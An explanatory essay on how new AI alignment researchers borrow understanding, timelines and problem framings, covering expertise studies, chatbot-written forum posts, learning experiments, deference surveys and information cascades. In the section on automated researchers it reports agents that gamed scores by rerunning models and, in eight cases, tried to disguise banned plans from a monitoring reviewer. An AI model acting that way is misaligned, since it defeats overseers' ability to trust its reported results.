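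Kwa was more sceptical than Turner. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, he had seen many papers with deep models behind them, "probably well over 5%". Wentworth replied that he would also expect well over 5%, and that 10–20% felt about right, so they disagreed less than it first seemed. Both were guessing, though, and people who present at a leading conference are not typical of everyone who uses machine learning.

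Kwa also suggested that many researchers do have models but sensibly trust experiments more. He mentioned two reinforcement learning methods, the less principled of which works better. Wentworth said that mathematical elegance was irrelevant. He argued that whoever invented either method had to realise that overly large updates were spoiling the training, which someone who just adjusted the available settings would probably never have discovered.

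Nathaniel Monson attended a prominent professor's research group meetings for about six months. Nearly all the professor's questions were about whether a model could do something or what would happen if the training changed. When Monson proposed finding out why something happened, the professor said he didn't see what new ability that would give the model. Monson compared him to a naturalist who studies behaviour rather than a biologist who studies anatomy, but still thought he was an exceptionally good researcher. His story fits Wentworth's description of the field. It also suggests that where experiments give quick answers, a person can reach the top without much interest in the explanatory models Wentworth values.

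The essay concerns machine learning and work in general, so using it to explain how new alignment researchers behave is an extrapolation. Wentworth's three conditions give a reason to expect role-play to do more harm in alignment than in selling houses, but they don't show how many newcomers are doing it.

### Words that point at nothing

A commenter on the essay, aysja, compared role-play to writing "tow the line" when one means "toe the line", where the writer knows when to use the phrase but has lost the image behind it. aysja had asked people who seemed to be role-playing at work why they were doing something. They could often give one or two answers, but they couldn't fit these into a broader picture and seemed bewildered by the question.

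Another commenter, Dumbledore's Army, borrowed the term "null pointer" from programming, where a pointer tells a program where to find something in memory and a null pointer leads nowhere. The commenter's example was a scientist who can repeat that results should be statistically significant, but sees no difference between running one experiment and reporting only the success out of twenty. By the usual standard, an experiment on a treatment that does nothing still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, so twenty such experiments have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving at least one.

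A third commenter, Dweomite, objected that people learn most phrases whole and use them well without knowing their origins. Dumbledore's Army had explained "toe the line" as stopping just short of a boundary, but it more likely comes from barefoot sailors lining up along the seams of a ship's deck. The mistake had not stopped anyone from understanding the phrase.

Dweomite is right about idioms, but the scientist needs the word "significant" to decide whether to believe a result, and she doesn't understand it well enough to do that. Technical terms in alignment are similar. Ines says that she trains her probe on the residual stream, the running record inside a language model that each layer reads and adds to. She doesn't need to know who named it, but she does need to know that the layers add to it one after another, or she won't understand why a probe that works at the twentieth layer may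 find nothing at the third.

### The sociologist who could talk physics

Fluent talk can also be a sign of real knowledge. In the mid-1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins began an intensive study of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was holding technical conversations with them, although he had never built any of their equipment or done their calculations. He called this ability interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines it as the ability to speak the language of a practice, which a person can learn from long immersion in practitioners' talk alone. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it.

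In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. A dissenting scientist had claimed that the team first needed more basic research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype's noise was already about as low as the big detectors required, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector that the big detectors would need. It had not. When Collins asked whether adding it could bring new noise, Barish said "Of course," though he thought it would be only a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

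Collins had taken his position from the dissenting scientist, so in a sense he was deferring, but he could continue the argument after Barish gave an answer that seemed to end it. In his write-up of the exchange, he asked readers to stop before his question about power recycling and work out what they would say next. Readers who had followed everything but had no reply would discover that a clear explanation had made them feel they understood the argument without enabling them to continue it. A newcomer could test their understanding of a well-written alignment essay in the same way, by stopping at the strongest objection and trying to answer it before reading on.

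Collins and Evans also tested this fluency with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden expert and a hidden pretender and tries to tell them apart. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but the rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his PhD, and the experimenters edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. He had also spent nearly a decade immersed in the field. Collins and Evans acknowledge all this, and say that most people who claim interactional expertise would probably fail even an idealised version of the test.

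In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins argues that such a person can make sound technical judgements. He calls this "walking the talk", as distinct from merely talking the talk. Managers of large projects rely on this ability to choose between technologies. Reviewers need it too, because they have rarely practised the exact specialism they are judging. Even working physicists master only one or two specialisms and understand the rest of their field through conversation. An interpretability researcher likewise learns most of what she knows about AI control by talking to the people who work on it.

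A physicist who reviewed an earlier book by Collins and Evans in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* was less impressed. The reviewer doubts their claim that many physicists get by without mathematics, and reports that an experimental gravitational-wave physicist called mathematics central to his work. If so, the ban on mathematical questions removed much of what separates a physicist from someone who talks like one. The reviewer would also rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and got into a heated argument with the physicists. He later called the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

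Both sides accept that being fluent in a field differs from being able to contribute to it, but they disagree about how much fluency makes possible. Collins's fluency differed from role-play because he knew which questions would weaken an argument, and he never passed himself off as a physicist outside the game. A twelve-week fellowship is far too short to acquire that fluency. A fellow may pick up the vocabulary at dinners and on forums in a month, and people who hear her use it may credit her with the understanding that took Collins years.

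### Posts that a chatbot wrote

Newcomers used to have to learn at least the vocabulary before they could write something that resembled alignment research, but now a chatbot can supply it. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon, a moderator of LessWrong, first estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's count put the average nearer eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one.

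Eight months later there were fewer of these and more posts that resembled interpretability research. A typical author reported that he and ChatGPT had spent months on experiments, such as removing parts of a model or altering its residual stream. He often added that he was no expert in machine learning but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The posts looked plausible at a glance, but they usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

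These accounts can't show what share of newcomers work like this. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them recommended LessWrong, so the forum probably receives a disproportionate amount of it. Moderators also read quickly and can misjudge. But the accounts show that moderators of a community that specialises in alignment now sometimes struggle to tell a serious beginner from someone who has only prompted a chatbot.

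This creates a problem for genuine students. One reply to Raemon pointed out that LessWrong had tolerated weaker work from students because comments help them improve. Soon a chatbot's posts may be better than a student's, and the people submitting them will learn nothing from comments on text they did not write. The reply suggested a separate channel for student work. LessWrong instead requires users to put a language model's output in marked blocks, under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its test for unmarked AI text, even from established users.

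A user named Dagon at first opposed labelling, arguing that the forum should judge writing by its quality, regardless of who or what wrote it. To make the point, Dagon posted a version of the argument written by Claude Opus 4.6. Raemon and another reader found it emptier than Dagon's own draft. Dagon reread it, agreed, and reversed position. Claude's version had seemed good enough at first glance that Dagon forgot to examine it as critically as something written unaided. Dagon understood the argument and still missed the fault, so a newcomer who doesn't understand the argument is even less likely to notice it.

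### What people learn while a machine helps

A beginner might still learn alignment by working with a chatbot, as people learn by working with a colleague. The best experiment on this question comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

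The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it.

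Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
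| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two people who scored 86% had worked in nearly the same way as the four who scored 39%. Both groups had the assistant write the code, but they differed in the questions they asked afterwards, which the finished program would not show. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions.

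Other experiments suggest that people learn more when they do more of the thinking themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and some of them could get help in the second phase only. People who worked longer on their own before asking for help improved more. After accounting for that time, the researchers found no clear effect from the number of requests. Second-phase scores also overestimated how well people who had used the help would do without it. The "AI" was only a button that revealed the position of one object, so the results may not apply to chatbot conversations.

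Some people learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim in either direction about whole populations.

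None of these studies involved alignment research, and most measured learning over hours or weeks. Shen and Tamkin's participants used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's, through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do the work without needing careful questions. Newcomers now have such agents, so a fellow could hand over a whole project and receive something that looks finished.

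### When the machine does the research well

The polished work described so far in this section has mostly been worse than it looked, but in August 2026 Anthropic published a case in which it was good. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned ten known faults in AI models to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each proposing a way to retrain a small model, trying it, reading the others' results and trying again.

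The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has made half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen.

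For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety developed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, each person spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead is luck. But when Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own.

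Much of the agents' research looks imitative. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper with an abstract, a motivation and at least five references. Their methods followed the dominant literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of them used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95% used variants of another. The agents did respond to evidence, and for two faults they switched techniques when a different one worked better. It is hard to say how well they understood why their methods worked. For these tasks it hardly mattered, because Wentworth's condition about feedback held unusually well. Every attempt received a score, and a hidden test caught methods that only seemed to work.

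The researchers had one monitor check each agent's code for forbidden shortcuts and another reject any paper that didn't match its code. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had only rerun the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer.

### What a polished paper now shows

A well-written paper with working code used to be fairly good evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was hard to produce one without that understanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the applicants to a fellowship understand their topic, and that 60% of those who do can produce a polished paper, compared with 10% of those who don't. A polished paper then raises the chance that its author understands the topic from 50% to 86%. If AI tools lift the 60% and 10% to 95% and 85%, a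 polished paper raises that chance only to 53%. The papers may all be better than before, but they no longer help much in choosing between applicants. Mentors learn more by asking an applicant about her work than by reading it.

Someone who only wants to use a result has less reason to care whether the researcher can explain it. If Ines's agent finds a better way to train her probe, and the probe also does better on questions neither of them has seen, the improvement is real either way. But a higher score on instructed lies would not address her mentor's warning about models that lie for their own purposes.

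Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure. They propose that people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods that pass them. Choosing the tests requires a view about which dangers matter and which measurements would reveal them, and Ines took this part of her project from her mentor.

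## Borrowed probability estimates

Ines took her P(doom) from other people too. In her first week she heard 30% from a researcher who had heard it in a talk. He may have known how the speaker defined "doom" and reached the figure, but he gave Ines only the number. As with the three-step calculation earlier, someone who knows only the result cannot tell which new evidence should change it.

Timelines lose their details in much the same way. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the single most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not, was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Someone who passes this on will probably just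 say "2030". The next person may leave out Kokotajlo's name, and the one after that may replace his milestone with "AGI", which people define in many ways. A new fellow then hears that people in the field expect AGI around 2030.

Something similar had already happened to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues. 2027 was his median estimate when they began. By the time the draft was nearly finished, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting and they all still found it plausible. Many news outlets then reported 2027 as a firm prediction.

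### The same ten people

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out themselves. If so, everyone may be treating everyone else's number as an independent impression when all the numbers come from the same small group (Clarke's example was ten people).

Clarke expected several kinds of harm. People would be too sure of their timelines because they would think they had more evidence than they did. They might hear the same view repeatedly and conclude that the community had largely settled the question. Small groups who talk mostly to each other might converge for no good reason, although he thought this could sometimes be useful because somebody should be preparing for each plausible timeline. People who never say how they defer also don't have to check whether they are deferring sensibly.

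A commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that many clever people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those clever people, who had also heard it from clever people, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter had forgotten what the threshold was, but he remembered that AI passed it about a year later. Although the dozen people were right, their agreement added almost nothing to what Hassabis had said.

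Technical reasons can hide this kind of borrowing, as they did when Ines accepted her mentor's explanation of why probes should work. Another commenter pointed out that such reasons are also filtered, because the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them.

Clarke recommends that people say whom they defer to and how. Someone might explain that she put her own numbers into a published forecasting model after half an hour's thought, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know the model well enough to say whether she accepts its assumptions. Someone else might say that she uses Ajeya Cotra's timelines because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. A third acceptable answer is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to." Clarke also wants people who ask for a timeline to ask where it came from. He thinks the same habits would help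 with P(doom). Ines could say that she picked up her 30% figure in her first week and has not examined it.

### Asking people whom they defer to

Clarke's essay linked to a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered it. Clarke published the results the following March in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

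Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each of these four was named roughly twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Weighting answers by rank, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

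Clarke and a colleague then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, along with "Bioanchors", the forecasting model associated with Cotra. They put Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a second cluster, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as her three authorities may therefore have been relying on something closer to one source than three.

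A handful of names dominated the answers, which gives Clarke's suspicion some support. But anyone could respond, and Clarke warns that the respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. The survey also didn't single out newcomers or ask how much weight people gave each name, and respondents may have disagreed about how much checking makes a borrowed view independent.

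Clarke was surprised that so many people named themselves, and wondered whether people with their own views were keener to answer because having them is "cool". Another forum user thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own, and suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. One likely respondent later wrote that she might have been too eager to say she had an inside view, when she really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around her, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

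The survey also recorded only whom respondents deferred to directly. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular authorities deferred to the popular ones. If so, the results understate how much deference there was.

### Counting one source five times

A short calculation shows how much damage repetition can do. Suppose Ines starts with a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. In odds this is 1:9, one chance that it will for every nine that it won't. She then reads a report whose evidence is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her odds by it:

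1:9 × 3 = 3:9, or 25%

Now suppose she never sees the report. Five fellows who have read it each tell her they have seen good evidence for 2030, but none of them mentions the report. If she treats them as five independent sources, she multiplies her odds by three each time.

| People she has counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9:9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27:9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81:9 | 90% |
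| 5 | 243:9 | 96% |

The evidence supports a probability of only 25%, however many people repeat it. Ines's 96% is also very hard to shift. If a new experiment counts against the claim exactly as strongly as the report counted for it, someone at 25% should go back to 10%, but Ines would only drop to 90%.

People often average timelines instead, which makes the mistake harder to see. Suppose five forecasters make independent errors, each typically about ten years. The errors partly cancel, so the average of their dates will typically be off by about four and a half years (10 ÷ √5). If four of them copied the fifth, the average is the fifth forecaster's date and will typically be off by about ten years. Ines would get a reasonable-looking year in either case, but if she treated the copied forecasts as independent, she would expect an error of about four and a half years instead of ten.

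### When copying is rational

Alignment researchers often call this kind of repetition an information cascade. The economists who developed the term used it for a different process, in which nobody counts the same evidence twice. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) asked what happens when sensible people face the same choice one after another, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not why.

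In a simple example, fellows decide in turn whether to join a research agenda that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each has privately looked into it and has a hint that is right 70% of the time. Ann goes first and joins because her hint is favourable. Bob goes next and also joins. He can work out Ann's hint from her choice, so either his own hint was favourable too, or it was unfavourable, the two cancelled out, and he joined on a coin toss.

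Carol's hint is unfavourable, but she knows that Ann's was favourable and that Bob's probably was, although he may have tossed a coin. Given all this, she should put the chance that the agenda is worthwhile at 57%, so she joins despite her own hint. Dan can see that Carol would have joined whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was.

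When hints are right with probability *p*, the chance that the group settles on the correct choice is

*p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

For *p* = 0.7 this comes to 75%, barely better than the 70% a fellow would manage alone. If the fellows had shared their hints, a large group would almost certainly have been right.

In this model nobody becomes too confident. An observer who sees Ann and Bob join should put the agenda's chances at 75%, and should keep that estimate after a hundred more people join. This makes the cascade fragile. If someone publishes a negative result no more reliable than a single hint, the next fellow should return to following her own evidence.

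People who count each copy of an estimate as new evidence become more certain with every copy. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call this mistake correlation neglect in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They review models in which people who make it become sure of a wrong answer, and in which a herd becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

The classic cascade also requires that people have only a few options. Someone who moves her estimate from 30% to 27% reveals much more about her evidence than someone who joins an agenda, and the next person can use that information. If everyone honestly reported a precise number and knew whom the others had listened to, such a cascade would not usually start. Double-counting is therefore probably the better explanation for how a P(doom) spreads, and the classic cascade for how fellows crowd into the same agenda. The distinction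 is less clear when people round their forecasts to "short timelines" or "long timelines".

Cascades are even more likely if forming a view takes effort. Ann's choice is as reliable as one hint. If Bob must spend time to get a hint of the same quality, it can at most cancel hers and leave him undecided, so he may as well copy her. Everyone after him reasons the same way, and the whole group ends up relying on Ann's one hint. A fellow who would need weeks to form her own view of timelines has much the same reason to copy someone else's.

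A slightly better-informed person who speaks first can have the same effect. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, ancient Israel's high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which would have prevented junior judges from following their elders.

The 2021 review cites evidence that people make mistakes by learning from each other's choices. For example, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down. But these are studies of patients, investors and shoppers. For alignment researchers, the models show what could happen, and Clarke's survey suggests only that some of the conditions for it are present.

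### How much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve

If a few people supply most of the numbers, their reliability matters a great deal. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that humanity was almost certain to lose to misaligned AI and should try to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel was especially worried about new members of the community, who tend to defer to famous people and may not know how widely opinions vary.

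His evidence was a set of old predictions, which he described as cherry-picked:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would destroy humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve itself and transform the world almost at once, without much computing power. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, which have since proved central to progress.

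Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and that he tended to state dramatic views too confidently. He added that a fuller survey would make the record look better. He acknowledged that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about 20, though he didn't think 20 was all that young.

Richard Ngo objected that Yudkowsky had helped open up a very difficult subject, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry." People with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. Ngo also saw a problem with rewarding calibration, which means, for example, being right 70% of the time when one says 70%. A person can become well calibrated by always reporting an all-things-considered view, but may have a poor model of the subject because most of that view came from other people. Someone who has an excellent model and reports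 only what it implies may be badly overconfident. If newcomers defer to whoever is best calibrated, they may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring, while those with original ideas lose influence.

Ngo's alternative was to allow for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take his ideas seriously. He gave an example. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks the claims behind his research are 90% likely to be true, and Ngo thinks 10%. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the rest:

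0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice Ngo's own figure, which he thought a small difference beside the other uncertainties in funding alignment research.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the exact numbers could matter far more than that. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. On that estimate, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is useful only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't end it anyway. Someone who puts the chance of doom below 50% would reduce the value of the same work by less than half. Although this was an argument about deference between two experienced researchers, Shah had one of its main numbers second-hand, and when another participant doubted the number, he took the doubt as evidence against it.

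Ngo then refined his view, which he later set out in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He proposed asking what each expert's worldview would recommend and looking for a compromise between the recommendations, instead of averaging probabilities. Shah found this reasonable, but pointed out that someone still has to decide how much influence each expert gets. Reducing one expert's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources.

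After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience and early insights. He also thought he might drop one of his examples. But he still believed that Yudkowsky's opinions influenced people independently of his arguments. He noted that the "dignity" essay had provoked a strong reaction although it contained no substantial new argument.

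Garfinkel and Ngo were partly answering different questions. Ngo is right that originality matters a lot when Ines is deciding which dangers deserve her attention. The cascade model gives him some support, because overconfident people in it act on their own evidence when others would copy, which helps those who come later. But for a number to repeat at dinner, she needs someone whose estimates tend to be right, and Garfinkel's examples are a reason to adjust Yudkowsky's estimate before using it.

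### Whether the agreement on short timelines is real

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 with *The problem of graceful deference*, which argued that most of the money and effort spent on reducing extinction risk went to projects that assumed AGI would arrive in less than ten years. He thought this consensus was "somewhat overconfident" and also "somewhat unreal", because fewer people had reached it independently than it seemed. He wanted people to admit when they had no reasons they would defend in a debate, or to name the two or three people they were relying on. He could then criticise what those people had written instead of arguing with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

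Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought that people planning a whole career in AI safety had less excuse for deferring. He said they could have used Yudkowsky's writing as background and formed their own judgements about strategy. At the time, Dai had seen good reason to disagree with Yudkowsky on several strategic questions. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of these questions could take a career, and that he could not have done it as a beginner, though he had often told newcomers to defer less.

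He gave no count of people who had borrowed their timelines, and the published forecasts support him only in part. The best-known forecasters don't all copy one another. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, although their ranges overlapped a good deal. Since then Kokotajlo has moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. They may have responded to the same evidence or to each other, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

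Forecasts from colleagues are harder to treat as independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, work together at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

Forecasters may find it difficult to keep their own views separate from other people's, even when they try. In 2026 one researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The researcher explained that this figure leaned towards a personal view, to avoid adding to a chain of deference, but admitted that the personal view was hard to separate from others' because it had come from talking to many different people.

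Partial dependence can make a large group of forecasters worth surprisingly little. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is only as good as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred of them are worth about two. Nobody can fill in *r* for AI timelines, because forecasters seldom publish a record of who influenced them, and the true dates are not yet known.

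The evidence is better for the other half of Benson-Tilsen's complaint, that the consensus is overconfident. Kokotajlo is among the most prominent advocates of short timelines, but his early-2026 forecast still left about a 24% chance that AI would not match top experts until after January 2037. A newcomer who got the idea of AGI within ten years indirectly from Kokotajlo, and treats it as settled, is more certain of it than he is. Progress since then may have strengthened the case for short timelines, but she can't say by how much without knowing what the forecast depended on.

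## Inherited problem framings and what happens when they fail

Ines could quickly correct a borrowed timeline if someone showed her a mistake in it. It would be much harder to give up a borrowed problem framing, which defines the problem, which questions matter and what would count as progress, because she has built her experiments and new skills around it. As long as the framing works, her results look much the same whether or not she understands it.

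Psychologists have described this difficulty in other skills. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts, who carry out a procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why it works. Both do well on familiar tasks, but their performance differs when conditions change.

Their example of a routine expert is an amateur gardener who repeatedly grows the same flowers in a greenhouse with controlled temperature and humidity. The flowers thrive, although she doesn't know what conditions they need or what is in the fertiliser. A traditional farmer can't control the weather, so he has to vary his methods from year to year, and he sees how the plants respond. When a disease arrives, he has some idea what to do.

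Hatano and Inagaki suggest that someone shows she understands a procedure by explaining why it works, judging which variations would also work, or modifying it when circumstances change. Someone who can do none of these can only try small adjustments or trial and error when the procedure stops working. Ines was in this position when her probe failed on new questions.

Hatano and Inagaki also speculate that people become more adaptive when the material varies, little depends on the result, and the people around them value asking why. In one experiment, students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Those who expected an evaluation spent longer and looked up more words, but did less to work out what the letter implied. Hatano and Inagaki call the evidence about causes scanty, and they weren't studying scientists, but their distinction suggests what to look for in research.

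If a researcher has only copied a framing, her work will probably look normal until one of the framing's assumptions fails. She is then likely to carry on as before, adjust details, or switch to whatever respected people do next. A researcher who understands the framing should be able to say which assumption failed, which results still hold, and what would make her return to the old approach. Either researcher might leave the topic or stay, so their reasons are more informative than their choice.

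### Decision theory in 2016

In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, he explained that a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible and which would stay stable when they reflected on themselves, and that this would help researchers learn how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and had added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

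He still thinks the longer explanation was true and useful. He could say what supported the project, so his deference there was not shallow. But his answer hid how he had come to choose the project.

He suspects that many people did something similar. It seems to him that Yudkowsky's early influence led people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". He thinks they could have avoided it while still deferring, by staying open to approaches they felt unable to judge and by saying whom they were following.

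Wei Dai thought that people planning a career in the field could have become experts themselves. He listed strategic errors by Yudkowsky that he thought were obvious at the time and had criticised in writing. According to Dai, Yudkowsky thought a small team could win a race to build safe AI, and worried too little that the attempt would inspire competitors. He underestimated how long hard problems would take to solve, including decision theory, which Dai described as still far from solved some 16 years later. He also focused on a takeover by misaligned AI at the expense of other dangers.

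Dai thinks that Yudkowsky is good at explaining the background to strategic questions, but that people were wrong to trust him to choose the strategy as well. He asked why they hadn't noticed the errors, and suggested that the reason might be their youth, Yudkowsky's overconfident writing, or the salary they took from an organisation he had founded. Benson-Tilsen answered that the salary had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. He attributed some of the deference to human nature, since people copy each other's priorities to stay in step with their group.

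This is unusually direct evidence of deference, because Benson-Tilsen is describing his own. But he is remembering it nine years later, and his larger claim depends on how far a campaign against AGI would have got in 2016, which nobody knows. The emphasis on technical work may have been a reasonable bet that turned out badly, although Dai's objections at the time count against this. People who were good at mathematics also had an ordinary reason to do it. They seem to have borrowed the judgement that technical work was the best way to prevent a catastrophe, and they could prove theorems without examining it.

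### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, have attracted far more researchers than decision theory did, and what happened when they disappointed people is better documented. They are meant to solve a problem in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little from a list of active neurons. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a pattern across many neurons.

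An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover these patterns. It converts the activity at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the list to rebuild the original activity. In the basic version, training reduces

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *z* is the list of strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second discourages the SAE from using many features at once. *λ* sets the balance between them. For one small Google model, a typical SAE turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will represent something a person can recognise, such as legal terminology.

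Teams at Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture introduced the method in 2023. Anthropic later used an SAE to strengthen the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge inside its model Claude, which then talked about the bridge constantly. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people he was mentoring. This is one observer's impression, but it plausibly explains how a framing could spread from a mentor to many newcomers.

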